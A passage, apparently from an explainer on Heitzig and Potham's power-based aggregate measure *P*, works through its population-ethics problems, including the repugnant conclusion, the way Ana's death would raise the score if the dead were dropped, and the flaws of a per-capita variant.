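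The product, by contrast, can be higher for a huge population with hardly any choice, because adding anyone with at least two options raises it. Ten people with 1,024 options each have 100 bits in total, and 101 people with two options each have 101. Adding up well-being has a similar implication, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion": an enormous number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of very good ones.

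*P* could favor smaller populations if the set of people it counts could change. Heitzig and Potham's model keeps that set fixed, so a person who loses everything still counts and lowers the score. But if a system dropped the dead from its list, Ana's death would raise *P* from 1 bit to almost 10 by removing the largest term. Adding newborns would lower *P* even if they went on to have excellent lives. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and who counts as human to arise in very large settings.

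One could divide the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm. Adding a second person with the same power would then leave the score unchanged. But the measure would no longer satisfy P4, since adding a very powerful person would raise the score by spreading Ana's deficit over more people. It would also keep the worst feature of the original, because removing Ana would raise the score from 2 bits to almost 10.
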